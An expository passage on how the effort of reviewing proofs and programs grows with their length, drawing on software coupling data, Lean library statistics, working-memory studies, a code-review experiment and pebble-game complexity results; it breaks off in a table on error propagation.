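The two versions of Linux are closer to one piece of work at two lengths. The larger version had 6,675 files, about 6.5 times as many as the smaller, and both had a propagation cost of 7.2%. Because the percentage was the same, the number of files that a change could affect grew in proportion to the program. An error introduced by changing an average file could affect about 74 files in the smaller version and about 480 in the larger. Density fell from 0.6% to 0.1%, roughly as it would if the number of dependencies per file had stayed the same. Layout B shows the same pattern when it doubles.

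Linux doesn't seem unusual in this respect. MacCormack and colleagues note that propagation cost stayed constant or fell as size increased in every program they had analysed. Software can therefore grow without each part having more direct premises, even though an error can reach more places.

The results for the core are slightly less favourable. Baldwin and colleagues measured it in 1,286 releases of 17 applications, which they don't consider a representative sample. Larger programs tended to have relatively smaller cores, often around 5% of their files, but in a program with 6,000 files that is still 300 files that a reviewer can't put in order of dependency. When they followed individual applications over time, the core's share fell in three, rose in two and stayed flat in eight, where the core therefore grew as fast as the program.

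In the other four applications, the share changed abruptly. One was the web browser Mozilla, whose core shrank from 680 files to 223 in December 1998, when its programmers redesigned it to be more modular. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, found that Mozilla was less modular than Linux before the redesign and more modular after it.

Proof libraries seem at first to support the assumption that coupling grows with length. *TheoremGraph* (2026) counts declarations and dependencies in 25 Lean libraries, and dividing one count by the other gives these figures for five of them:

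| Library | Declarations | Dependencies per declaration |
|---|---|---|
| formal-conjectures | 639 | 1.5 |
| Sphere-Packing-Lean | 821 | 1.2 |
| sphere-packing-math-inc | 4,125 | 6.3 |
| physlib | 8,205 | 11.4 |
| Mathlib (three versions combined) | 351,397 | 26.6 |

Much of this increase probably comes from how dependencies are counted. The smaller libraries take most of their premises from Mathlib, but the figures include only dependencies within the same library. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a report on a project to translate a large body of group theory into Lean, indicates the size of the effect. The project's own material behind one major theorem has 30,298 items, with an average of 6.1 dependencies per item. Including the parts of Mathlib that this material relies on raises the count to 74,922 items and the average to 19.3. When only its own material is counted, the project is about seven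 times as large as sphere-packing-math-inc but has almost the same number of dependencies per item.

Li and colleagues expect the number of premises per proof to have a limit, because people can handle only so many at once. That is plausible for proofs written by people, but AI systems might not have the same limit. Li and colleagues also had only one detailed snapshot of Mathlib, so they couldn't test whether the number was still rising.

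The best available data on AI reasoning come from Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *DAG-Math*. They collected 2,894 correct solutions to mathematical problems, written by language models, with the premises of each step listed. Harder problems had longer solutions, but each step had about 1.3 premises on average at every level of difficulty. Density fell as the problems became harder, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the longer solutions consist of semi-independent parts. They may be right, but the fall in density is weak evidence, because with 1.3 premises per step, density would be about 14% for 20 steps and 7% for 40 however the steps were connected.

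Their results for problems from a 2025 mathematics competition are consistent with a small increase in premises per step as solutions get longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's correct solutions averaged 21.5 steps and about 1.5 premises per step, while its incorrect ones averaged 40.5 steps and about 1.7 premises per step. At that rate, doubling the length would add about 17% to the number of premises per step, and the total number of dependencies would grow as length to the power of about 1.2. However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of whatever made the solutions wrong, and GPT-4.1 had about 1.2 premises per step in both correct and incorrect solutions.

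All of these solutions are very short compared with a task that takes a person 27 hours. The boundary could also be rising despite an average of 1.3. In the harder problems, the most used step supported noticeably more of the later steps. A result that stays in use for a long time adds to the boundary even if every step has few premises.

The number of premises per step often stays about the same as work gets longer, at least when people have organised the work well enough to keep extending it. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that the number rises with length.

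### What the measures miss

A measure of coupling can include only recorded dependencies. In Mathlib, 74.2% of dependencies don't appear in the source text. When an author writes a + 0 = a, for example, Lean automatically adds references to the facts that give "+" and "0" their meaning. An average declaration has about 27 premises, but a reader sees only about seven of them. Lean records the rest, but most other work has no such record.

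The links that authors declare can also be a poor guide. On average, a Mathlib file imports about three others but uses material from about 28, because importing a file also gives access to everything that file imports. Yet the median file uses only 1.6% of what its imports make available. Counting imports would miss most of the files a reviewer might need to consult, while counting everything available would include a great deal they could ignore.

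In ordinary software, counting function calls misses files that share data without calling each other. Some researchers instead look for files that programmers tend to change together, which can reveal dependencies of any kind. MacCormack and colleagues cite work by Cataldo and colleagues in which changes to such files took longer to complete. This is some evidence that hidden dependencies slow people down, although making a change is different from reviewing one. Finding these files also requires maintenance records, which projects don't keep consistently.

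Another weakness is that all these measures give every dependency the same weight. The rule that everything equals itself is one of the most used items in Mathlib, with 69,580 uses, but no reviewer would need to look it up. Many readers would have to look up the Chinese remainder theorem, which isn't among the 100 most used. Some dependencies also matter only to certain readers. In Mathlib, 43.9% of dependencies occur only in proofs, so someone who trusts a theorem and needs only its statement can ignore them. A measure designed for reviewers would weight each dependency by the time needed to recover it, which would differ between reviewers.

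## How much a reviewer can hold in mind

Near the end of layout C, where every step uses all the earlier ones, a reviewer needs up to 23 earlier results. Psychologists' estimates of how much people can keep in mind at once are well below 23, though they don't all measure the same thing.

### Working memory and chunks

*Working memory* is the part of memory that holds information briefly while a person uses it, for example to work out which earlier word a pronoun refers to. The best-known estimate of its capacity, seven items plus or minus two, comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, points out that Miller probably meant the number as a rhetorical device. Miller was more interested in how people get around the limit by grouping items into *chunks*.

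Cowan defines a chunk as a group of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. This is close to the definition of a module, except that the connections are in a person's memory rather than in the work. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items to most people, but only four chunks to someone who recognises the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS.

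Cowan's own estimate is three to five chunks, with an average of about four. It comes from experiments that stop people from forming larger chunks or silently repeating the items, for instance by making them say the same word over and over while they see a list. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment of this kind by Chen and Cowan, in which people recalled about three chunks whether each was a single word or a pair of words they had learned together. People who are free to rehearse usually remember more. How much people recall also depends on the material. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can recall around eight digits and close to six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes.

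Psychologists still disagree about what causes the limit. Some of the researchers Cowan argues against think that memories fade with time and that the number of items doesn't matter in itself. Cowan considers the question of fading unsettled. If the limit is on the number of items, the boundary is the right thing to measure. If memories fade, a reviewer could forget a result from an hour ago even when it is the only one they need, so the distance between a step and its premises would matter as well.

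### How many variables a person can relate at once

Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, distinguish remembering a result from using it together with others. When a person adds 79 and 86 in their head, they only have to store a partial result for later, but they have to use 9 and 6 together to add them. Halford and colleagues measure the difficulty of a mental process by the number of variables a person has to relate at the same time. For example, someone's choice of restaurant may depend on how much money they have, the effect of money may depend on the importance of the occasion, and both may depend on how hungry they are. This choice relates four variables, which Halford and colleagues consider roughly the limit for adults.

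The number of steps doesn't count towards this limit. Counting a box of peas takes many steps, but none of them is demanding. It is much harder to work out what day tomorrow is if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday. (The answer is Wednesday.) That puzzle has only a few elements, but each is hard to settle without considering the others.

Halford and colleagues tested the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They gave 30 academics bar graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, a drug's benefit may depend on the patient's age, and the effect of age on that benefit may depend on the patient's sex, which makes a three-way interaction. The participants had to complete a written description to match each graph. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and with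 five variables people did no better than chance. The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, reported that participants given four-way interactions made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

The problems in this experiment were deliberately hard to split up. Outside the laboratory, people get around the limit by breaking a problem into parts they can handle one at a time, or by treating several variables as one. But Halford and colleagues warn that combining variables hides the relations between them. An accountant who thinks of profit as a single number can compare it across ten branches, but can't see whether a fall in profit came from lower sales or higher costs.

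A step with many premises therefore isn't always hard to check. If each of the 23 lemmas behind the theorem in the previous section proves a separate case, the reviewer can check them one at a time and never has to relate more than a few things at once. A contract clause with only five premises could be harder to check if its effect depends on how all five combine. The AI-written mathematical solutions discussed above averaged about 1.3 premises per step, so most of their steps should be well within the limit.

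### Element interactivity

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller introduced to explain why some material is hard to learn, has a concept close to coupling called *element interactivity*. It is the extent to which a person must consider the elements of some material together to understand them. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) gives the example of learning chemical symbols. There are many symbols, but a student can learn that Na stands for sodium without knowing that Cl stands for chlorine. Balancing a chemical equation may involve fewer elements, but the student has to consider them together. The symbols are like the separate chains of layout A, and the equation is more like layout C.

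Unlike coupling, element interactivity depends on the person. Chen and colleagues count 28 interacting elements for a novice learning to solve a/b = c for a, but only one for an expert who remembers the whole solution. The dependency graph of the solution is the same for both, so one reviewer could find the same work much harder than another does.

The count of 28 can't be compared with Cowan's four chunks because it includes individual symbols as well as acts such as noticing that two terms cancel. Another analyst could also easily divide the solution differently. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as an estimate and note that most experiments compare only tasks with very large differences in interactivity. The measure explains well why interdependent material is harder, but it can't be used to predict how many dependencies are too many for a particular reviewer.

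Cognitive load theory also suggests one reason reviewing can be easier than doing the work. A novice solving an equation has to think about the goal, the current position and the possible moves, some of which lead nowhere. A novice studying a worked example can concentrate on a few elements at a time, because someone else has already chosen the moves. A reviewer has the same advantage but, unlike the student, can't assume the work is correct. A reviewer who suspects that the whole approach is wrong may have to consider other moves too.

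### Tracing a program from memory

Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, measured how much people remember while working out what a program does. They ran four experiments, each with 15 people recruited online who had passed a short test of reading Python code. They told participants not to take notes.

In the first experiment, participants saw ten statements such as "x = 4" for two seconds each, and then had to recall every variable's value. They remembered an average of 6.5 values when the variables had single-letter names and 7.2 when they had common nouns as names, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third of the participants averaged at least nine out of ten with both types of name, so a longer list might have produced a higher average. These figures don't contradict Cowan's estimate of four chunks, because participants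 could rehearse or group the pairs.

The second experiment was closer to review. Participants worked through an 11-line program one line at a time and couldn't look back. Each line after the first two added or subtracted values from earlier lines, and the program ended at the first wrong answer. Participants reached line 7.9 on average, and Crichton and colleagues estimated from this that participants could hold about six variables in mind. That is slightly fewer than in the first experiment, but again the difference wasn't statistically significant.

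In 53 of the 101 mistakes, the participant could have reached the answer by using the value of the wrong variable. These mistakes typically came around line 7, while other calculation errors came around line 3 or 4. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because there are more variables to confuse by line 7, so an ordinary arithmetic slip is more likely to match the result of a mix-up by chance. But a study of word lists, Oberauer's *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (2019), supports the main finding. People made more errors as the lists got longer, mainly because they confused the correct word with another word from the same list. They very rarely gave a word that wasn't on it.

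Misremembering a result is probably worse for a reviewer than forgetting it. A reviewer who forgets a result knows to look it up, but one who misremembers it may see no reason to check, and could then approve a faulty step or reject a sound one.

In the third experiment, participants read a seven-line program in which each line stayed blurred until they moved the mouse over it. In 45% of trials, people started at the top and worked down. In the rest, they started with the last line and looked up what they needed, which led them to return to each line 1.37 more times on average. Crichton and colleagues interpret these returns as signs of forgetting, although people may also have looked back to make sure. In the fourth experiment, where the program consisted of separate functions, the two approaches did not differ significantly.

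The third experiment also varied the distance between the line that set a variable and the line that used it, but this had no significant effect on how often people looked back. This is some evidence against a strong role for fading memory, but only over seven lines. Crichton and colleagues also describe earlier work on mental arithmetic by Graham Hitch, who concluded that each calculation people do after reaching an intermediate result makes them more likely to forget it.

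Reviewing a real program can require remembering more than people managed in these experiments. Crichton and colleagues analysed every function in Python's standard library and counted the variables at each point that later lines still used, which is essentially the size of the boundary. The count reached 18 in some functions. Those variables may be easier to remember than random digits because they have meaningful names and purposes. But a reviewer usually has to know what is true of a variable for every possible input, and Crichton and colleagues expect this to take more working memory than tracking a single number.

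### An experiment with 50 code reviewers

The most direct evidence about review comes from Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. They asked 50 software developers, 46 of them professionals, to review three changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. The changes contained a few genuine defects and others the researchers had added. Reviewers had no time limit and could scroll through and search the code.

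Some of the defects were *delocalized*, meaning that combining knowledge of several parts of the code was necessary to find them or made them much easier to find. For example, one function moved a column from one position to another, but the line that called it gave the two positions in the wrong order. The call looked correct until the reviewer compared it with the function's definition elsewhere in the change.

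| Code change | Lines shown | Defects | Delocalized defects | Average review time | Average share of defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 1 | 8.5 minutes | 59% |
| Large, A | 490 | 9 | 2 | 23.9 minutes | 35% |
| Large, B | 233 | 10 | 3 | 26.9 minutes | 35% |

After the reviews, 45 of the developers took a working memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Baum and colleagues compared the scores with the number of defects each developer had found, using *Kendall's tau*. This statistic is 1 if the person with the higher score always found more defects, 0 if there is no tendency either way, and −1 if that person always found fewer. It was 0.24 for delocalized defects and −0.01 for the others.

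The argument about dependencies predicts this pattern, because working memory should help when a reviewer has to combine separate parts and matter much less when the defect is visible in one place. But the correlation is modest. Without ties, a tau of 0.24 would mean that the reviewer with the better memory found more delocalized defects in 62% of pairs of reviewers and fewer in 38%. There were also only six delocalized defects to find. The true relationship could be somewhat stronger, because half of the developers scored at least 45 out of 50 on the memory test, which left little room to distinguish the best. The study only observed differences between people, so something else about those with good memories could also explain the result.

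The number of delocalized defects that reviewers found was more strongly associated with the time they spent (0.44) than with their working memory. Regular reviewing practice (0.31) was also a slightly stronger correlate than working memory. Baum and colleagues concluded that people with average memories can still do valuable reviews.

The size of the change made a much larger difference. Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones. Since some defects are harder to find than others, Baum and colleagues also compared defects of a single type, calls with two values in the wrong order. Reviewers caught the one in the small change 76% of the time. Change A, one of the large changes, had two, and reviewers caught each of them between 32% and 40% of the time, whether or not they saw that change first among the large ones.

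Review time grew much more slowly than the code. The large changes had about 8 and 16 times as many lines as the small one but took only about three times as long to review, which corresponds to exponents of roughly 0.6 and 0.4 in T(n) = c · n^a. However, reviewers found a smaller share of the defects in the large changes. They spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change, 7 on change B and 3 on change A (which included a lot of code that had only moved). The experiment therefore doesn't show how long they would have needed to find 59% of the defects in the large changes.

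Baum and colleagues warn that reviewers may have been less effective on the large changes because they were less motivated to read them carefully, rather than because their memories were overloaded. If overload were the cause, people with lower memory scores should have lost more effectiveness on the large changes, but the researchers found no reliable sign of this. Motivation does seem to have weakened during the experiment. Average review time fell from 30 minutes for the first large change to 21 for the second, and 37 people gave up during one or the other. Everyone also reviewed the small change first, when they were less tired. Tiredness is probably not the whole explanation, though, because reviewers caught the wrongly ordered values about as often in the second large review as in the first.

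The study also tested whether reviewers find defects faster when the order of a change keeps related parts together than when it separates them. The median was 10.1 defects per hour with related parts together and 7.0 with them separated, but the averages were much closer, at 9.9 and 9.1, and neither difference was statistically significant. Baum and colleagues had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants to detect the effect they expected. Asked which change was more complicated, 26 people chose the one with related parts separated, 13 chose the other, and 11 saw no difference, so a benefit from keeping related parts together remains plausible.

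### Expertise, notes and search tools

Experience lets reviewers hold more information in each chunk, which is a serious objection to any fixed limit. Someone who recognises a standard sorting method can remember it as one item instead of tracking its variables. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Bergersen and Gustafsson in which working memory influenced programming performance through programmers' knowledge of programming. But knowledge helps most when the work follows a familiar pattern, and may help less with a new kind of proof or an unusual program. A reviewer who recognises a pattern may also overlook a small deviation from it, because they have stopped checking the details inside the chunk.

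Notes are a simpler way around the limit. Chen and colleagues mention that writing some elements down reduces the number people have to hold in working memory. Cowan excludes experiments in which the items stay visible, because people can keep looking back at them. Reviewers nearly always have the work in front of them, so neither four chunks nor seven pairs limits the size of the work they can check.

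Notes and search are less useful when the reviewer doesn't know that two parts are related. The developers in Baum and colleagues' experiment could search the code, and some did so intensively, but those with better working memory still tended to find more delocalized defects. This may be because a reviewer has to remember something about the first part to notice that the second conflicts with it.

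Review software gives reviewers limited help with keeping information in mind. Crichton and colleagues pointed out that the review interface of GitHub, a popular code-sharing site, had no margin notes or other temporary annotations. In *Towards Modeling and Improving Human-Centered Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander (2025) writes that the first dedicated review tool, released in 1990, already showed the old and new code side by side, and that the most popular tools still rely on the same core features. She expects reviewers to face more and more AI-written code, and argues for tools that supply information when the reviewer needs it.

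A fixed limit on memory matters more in longer work if the number of results a reviewer must keep in mind at once rises with length. If that number rises from three to six when the work doubles, a reviewer who can hold four results can check the shorter version from memory but has to keep going back in the longer one. Measurements on short work could therefore miss the effect entirely. With good notes the reviewer can still finish the longer version, but needs extra time to find and reread each missing result.

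## Why forgetting earlier steps can make review time grow faster than the work

A reviewer who has forgotten an earlier result can either look it up or work it out again. The choice has a large effect on how fast review time grows. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied the same choice for machines with limited memory, using a puzzle called the *pebble game*.

### The pebble game and the blackboard

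The player has a dependency graph and a supply of pebbles. A pebble on a step means that its result is currently in memory. The graph starts empty, and the player must put a pebble on every step at least once, using two kinds of move:

1. Place a pebble on a step whose premises all have pebbles. A step without premises can receive one at any time.
2. Remove a pebble from any step.

The memory used is the largest number of pebbles on the graph at once, and the time is the number of moves. For a reviewer, placing a pebble means checking a step with all its premises in mind, and removing one means forgetting a result. Only placements take the reviewer time.

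Nordström (2013), in *Pebble Games, Proof Complexity, and Time-Space Trade-offs*, describes someone presenting a proof on a blackboard. They may write down a starting assumption, add a line that follows from lines already on the board, or erase a line to make room. The memory a proof needs is the largest number of lines on the board at once. If the presenter needs an erased line later, they have to derive it again.

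The order of the lines can change how large the board must be. *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Nordström, 2015) discusses a nine-line proof that lists its five assumptions first. In that order, the board holds six lines as soon as the first new line is added. If each assumption is added only shortly before it is used, the board never needs to hold more than four.

Some proofs need very little memory however long they are. *Short Proofs May Be Spacious* (Nordström, 2008) gives the example of checking that 510,510 is the product of seven prime numbers. Given the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, a person can multiply the numbers one at a time while remembering only the product so far, the count so far and the current number. A longer list would take longer to check, but the person would still need to remember only three things.

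### Enough memory for a single pass

Bilardi and De Stefani prove how much memory is enough to avoid repeating any work. If a reading order puts premises first, and its largest boundary is b, meaning that later steps still need at most b earlier results at any point, then b + 1 pebbles are enough to pebble all n steps in 2n moves.

The proof uses a simple strategy. The player places a pebble on each step in order and, after each placement, removes the pebbles from any results that no later step uses. Every premise still has its pebble when a step needs it, because the player removes a pebble only after the last use of that result. Just before each placement, only results that the remaining steps need have pebbles, so there are at most b pebbles on the graph, and the placement adds one more. Each step gains and loses a pebble once, which makes 2n moves.

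Layout B, the single chain of 24 steps, therefore needs two pebbles. Layout A, with its six chains of four, also needs two if the reviewer finishes each chain before starting the next. Layout C, in which every step uses all the earlier ones, needs 24. With that much memory, a reviewer makes 24 checks in any of the three layouts, and 48 if the work doubles. Even in layout C, the number of checks grows linearly as long as the reviewer's memory grows with the boundary. But human memory is limited to about four chunks.

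### What happens with less memory

With fewer pebbles, the player may have to remove one from a result that a later step needs, and then re-derive that result. If its premises have lost their pebbles too, the player must re-derive them first.

Theorems about the extra time give either an *upper bound*, which is enough time for every graph, or a *lower bound*, which is the time that certain graphs need whatever strategy the player uses. Nordström (2015) surveys both kinds in *New Wine into Old Wineskins*, mostly for graphs in which the number of premises per step has a fixed limit. Demaine and Liu (2017) prove the lower bound in the last row of this table in *Inapproximability of the Standard Pebble Game and Hard to Pebble Graphs*.

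| Pebbles for n steps | Upper bound (enough for every graph) | Lower bound (some graphs need this much) |
|---|---|---|
| n | 2n moves | n moves |
| A multiple of n / log log n | Polynomial in n, if the multiple is large enough | More than any polynomial, if the multiple is small enough |
| A multiple of n / log n | Exponential in a power of n, if the multiple is large enough | Exponential in a power of n |
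| A fixed number k | Proportional to n^k, if k pebbles are enough at all | Proportional to n^k |

The last row is the most relevant to people, because even n / log n is about 50,000 for a million steps, far more than a person can keep in mind. The row's upper bound holds because there are at most about n^k ways to arrange k pebbles on n steps, and a sensible player never repeats an arrangement. Demaine and Liu also let the player slide a pebble from a premise to the step that uses it, which saves exactly one pebble. In their version, a player with four pebbles may need time proportional to n⁴, so doubling the work can multiply the time by 16.

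No step in Demaine and Liu's graphs has more than two premises, so review time can grow much faster than the work even if the number of premises per step never rises. Re-deriving forgotten steps has the same effect on review time as the assumption that coupling grows with length, because each premise takes longer to recover as the work gets longer.

Nordström's survey describes a construction by Carlson and Savage that shows how this can happen. In a version with four levels, each level above the lowest has 30 long chains, all of which use the same 60 results. Half of these are the final results of the level below, and the other half come from 30 small side calculations. This graph has 11,402 steps, again with at most two premises each. With about 90 pebbles, the player can keep every result still in use and finish in about 23,000 moves.

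The player can also finish with six pebbles, but each side calculation on the top level uses five of them. During each one, the player loses nearly everything from the level below and has to derive it again later. Doing so requires going back repeatedly to the level below that, and so on down. For this graph, the survey's lower bound gives more than a million moves.

Finding a different proof doesn't always avoid the problem. *Understanding Space in Resolution* (Ben-Sasson and Nordström, 2009) constructs logical formulas of size n, each of which has one proof with length proportional to n and another that a person could check with a fixed amount of memory, but no proof with both properties. A proof that a person can check on a board with room for s lines must have a length at least proportional to (n/s)², so with a board of fixed size, doubling n makes this minimum length four times as long.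 This lower bound applies only to one family of formulas in one formal system, called resolution.

Working out how much memory a graph needs is also hard. Demaine and Liu prove that finding the minimum number of pebbles is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This holds even if the answer is allowed to be off by almost the cube root of n.

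Reviewers can save some memory by assuming a result and checking it later, as people do when they read the main theorem before its lemmas. In the *black-white pebble game*, a white pebble represents such an assumption. The player may place one on any empty step, but may remove it only when all the premises of that step have pebbles. For a tree of dependencies in which each result has two premises and the longest path has ten arrows, allowing white pebbles reduces the number of pebbles needed from 12 to 8. An assumption still occupies memory until the reviewer has checked it.

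These lower bounds prove that a shortage of memory can make time grow much faster than the work. But theorists designed the graphs behind them to be difficult, so the bounds don't show how often ordinary proofs or programs have such a structure.

### Checking every step from scratch

Re-deriving earlier steps takes the most time when a reviewer starts again at every step. This could happen if they check one step at a sitting, keep no notes, and refuse to rely on anything they can't remember. Nordström's survey describes the corresponding operation on a graph, called *unfolding*, which gives every step its own copy of each premise and of everything that premise depends on, so no two steps share a premise. The reviewer makes one check for each step in the unfolded graph.

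In a chain, checking the fourth step from scratch takes four checks, so reviewing a chain of four steps takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 checks. Layout A has six such chains and takes 60 checks. Layout B takes 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300.

In layout C, step 1 takes one check. Step 2 takes two, because the reviewer has to check step 1 again. Step 3 takes one check of its own, one for step 1 and two for step 2, which makes four. Each further step takes twice as many checks as the one before, so step 24 takes 2^23 checks and all 24 steps together take 2^24 − 1.

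| Layout | Checks for 24 steps | Checks for 48 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 120 | × 2 |
| B | 300 | 1,176 | × 3.9 |
| C | 16,777,215 | about 281 trillion | × 17 million |

At five minutes a check, reviewing the 24 steps takes five hours in layout A, 25 hours in layout B and about 160 years of nonstop work in layout C. Layout C takes longer than layout B because it has a great many paths between most pairs of steps, and the reviewer repeats the work along every path.

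Review time in layout B grows almost quadratically, although no step has more than one premise. Limited memory alone would not force anyone to recheck steps in these layouts. Two pebbles are enough for a single pass through layout B. In layout C, the last step needs 24 pebbles under the rules of the game, and anyone who has 24 can finish in a single pass. The table therefore applies to reviewers who lose or distrust their earlier verdicts, perhaps after an interruption, not to everyone with a small memory.

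### Looking results up in notes

Most reviewers can take notes, and the *red-blue pebble game* represents this with two colours of pebble. A red pebble represents a result the reviewer has in mind, and a blue pebble represents one in their notes. The player can use any number of blue pebbles but only a limited number of red ones, and can check a step only when all its premises have red pebbles.

Papp and Wattenhofer (2020), in *On the Hardness of Red-Blue Pebble Games*, mostly count only the transfers between fast and slow memory, because computers usually calculate much faster than they move data. For a reviewer, though, reading that a lemma holds normally takes less time than checking it again, so a reviewer with trusted notes would seldom re-derive anything.

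With notes, the time grows much more slowly. Suppose no step has more than d premises and the player has at least d + 1 red pebbles. Before each check, the player needs at most d + 1 transfers to make room and d to bring in the premises, so the whole graph takes at most (2d + 1) · n transfers, which is linear in n if d stays fixed. This bound holds even for graphs that need time proportional to n^k when the player has no notes. A reviewer needs even fewer transfers because a written note stays on the page after they read it, so they can write each result down once and read it once for each step that uses it.

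In layout C, the last step has 23 premises, so the condition about red pebbles would require a reviewer to keep 24 results in mind at once. Nobody can do that, so the review would be impossible under these rules. Papp, Sobczyk and Yzelman (2025) relax the rule in *The Impact of Partial Computations on the Red-Blue Pebble Game* by letting the player take in a step's premises one at a time, like someone adding up a column of figures. Two red pebbles are then enough for any graph, one for the premise and one for the partly finished step. A reviewer can work like this if each premise covers a separate case, but not if the step depends on how all its premises combine.

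Taking premises in one at a time can also reduce rereading. Suppose the steps of a long chain rely alternately on two sets of five definitions, and the reviewer can hold seven items in mind. If they finish each step before starting the next, they have to reread five definitions every time. They could instead keep the first set in mind, do the part of each step that depends on it, and note the partial results, then go through the whole chain with the second set in mind. Papp and colleagues show that this takes only two transfers per step.

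### Review times with notes

Suppose that checking a step takes five minutes with its premises at hand, including the time to write down the result. Looking up each premise takes one more minute, and the reviewer can take premises in one at a time. For n steps with D dependencies, the review time in minutes is

T = 5n + D

Layout A has 24 steps and 18 dependencies, so reviewing it takes 120 + 18 = 138 minutes. Doubling the layout gives twelve chains of four steps.

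| Layout | Dependencies, 24 steps | Review time | Dependencies, 48 steps | Review time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 138 minutes | 36 | 276 minutes | × 2.0 |
| B | 23 | 143 minutes | 47 | 287 minutes | × 2.0 |
| C | 276 | 396 minutes | 1,128 | 1,368 minutes | × 3.5 |

Notes remove almost all of the difference between layouts A and B. With notes, layout C takes less than seven hours instead of 160 years, but its review time still grows faster than the work, with an exponent of about 1.8 between these two lengths. For much longer work of the same kind, the exponent would approach 2, because looking up premises would take nearly all of the review time.

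If each step has p premises on average, the formula becomes T = (5 + p) · n. With trusted notes, review time therefore grows faster than the number of steps only if the average number of premises per step rises as the work gets longer.

Even then, a small rise in the number of premises per step has little effect on review time. Suppose doubling the length raised that number from about 1.5 to 1.75, as it seemed to in one set of AI-written solutions. The time per step would rise from 6.5 to 6.75 minutes, so doubling the work would multiply the review time by 2.08 instead of 2. If the number of premises per step kept rising by the same percentage with every doubling, lookups would eventually take up most of the review time, but only in solutions many times longer.

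Remembering a few results saves time but doesn't stop review time from growing faster than the work. Suppose a reviewer of layout C always keeps the first three results in mind. This saves 66 lookups in the shorter version and 138 in the longer one, which reduces the times to 330 and 1,230 minutes. The longer version now takes 3.7 times as long as the shorter one, a slightly larger increase than before, because the three remembered results are a smaller share of what the reviewer needs in the longer version.

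These figures assume that a lookup takes a minute however long the notes are. If it took one minute in 24 steps of notes and two minutes in 48, doubling layout B would raise its review time to 334 minutes, 2.3 times the original. A reviewer could avoid most of the increase in time per lookup with numbered steps and a search function, provided they know what to search for.

### How well the model fits a reviewer

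The work usually states many of its results, so a reviewer who has forgotten Lemma 4 can reread the statement. If they ticked the margin after checking the proof, they don't need to check it again. For a well-written proof, the game with notes is therefore much closer to real review than the game without them.

The game without notes fits better when the work doesn't include its intermediate results. Programmers seldom write down what is true of each variable at each line, so a reader has to work this out and may have to do so again after forgetting it. Crichton and colleagues counted up to 18 variables still in use at one point in a Python function, which suggests that a reader of ordinary code can need a lot of this information at once.

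Notes can also be wrong or incomplete, whereas a blue pebble in the red-blue game is a perfect copy of the result. For example, a reviewer might write that a function returns a positive number but leave out that this holds only for non-empty lists. They may approve a faulty step if they rely on the note, but they have to re-derive the result if they don't trust it.

A small extension of the example shows how much distrust matters. Suppose that the reviewer distrusts a share q of the notes they look up. For each of those, they spend five minutes checking the step again and must also recover its p premises, some of which they may distrust too. The average time R to recover a premise is then

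R = 1 + q · (5 + p · R), which gives R = (1 + 5q) / (1 − p · q)

With three premises per step and one note in ten distrusted, R is about 2.1 minutes instead of one, but review time still grows linearly. The second formula holds only while p · q is less than 1, which with three premises per step means distrusting fewer than one note in three. At or above that limit, re-derivations trigger so many others that the average recovery time keeps rising as the chains of premises get longer, and review time grows superlinearly even though p is constant. At 1.3 premises per step, the average in the AI-written solutions, the reviewer would have to distrust about 77% of their notes to reach the limit. The formula also overstates this risk, because a sensible reviewer would correct a note after re-deriving the result and trust it the next time.

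Counting pebbles is a simplification. Nordström acknowledges that the number of lines on the board understates the memory a computer needs, because each line takes up more than a fixed amount of space. Ben-Sasson and Nordström therefore also measure the total size of the lines. Neither measure describes human memory well. An expert may remember five related results as one chunk, while a novice may need several chunks for a single complicated result. People also half-remember results or confuse them with others, which pebbles can't represent because a pebble is either on a step or not.

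A reviewer who understands why an argument works can often reconstruct a forgotten result faster than they first checked it. If re-deriving a result takes one minute instead of five, and they still remember its premises, they lose no time by working it out again instead of looking it up. The model leaves out this understanding, so it probably overestimates how long re-derivation takes in familiar work. Its estimate should be more accurate for a reviewer who has followed each step without seeing how the whole argument fits together.

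## How an early error spreads to later steps

The calculations about memory covered only correct steps. A reviewer also has to deal with wrong ones, which can make later results wrong even if the author makes no further mistakes. A *native error* is a mistake in a step itself, and an *inherited error* is a wrong result that comes only from a wrong premise. If someone adds up a list of invoices incorrectly and then correctly calculates 20% tax on the total, the total is a native error and the tax is an inherited one.

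### How many steps end up wrong

Suppose each of 24 steps independently has a 2% chance of introducing an error, and every error spreads to all the steps that depend on it, directly or indirectly. The chance that no step introduces an error is 0.98^24, or about 62%, and the average number of errors introduced is 0.48, regardless of how the steps depend on each other.

The number of wrong steps depends on the layout. If a step relies on k − 1 others, directly or indirectly, its result is right only when all k steps are free of native errors, so it is wrong with probability 1 − 0.98^k. The value of k runs from 1 to 4 in each chain of layout A and from 1 to 24 in layouts B and C. Adding up these probabilities for all the steps in a layout gives its average number of wrong steps.

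| Layout | Wrong steps among 24 | Wrong steps among 48 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2.4 | × 2.0 |
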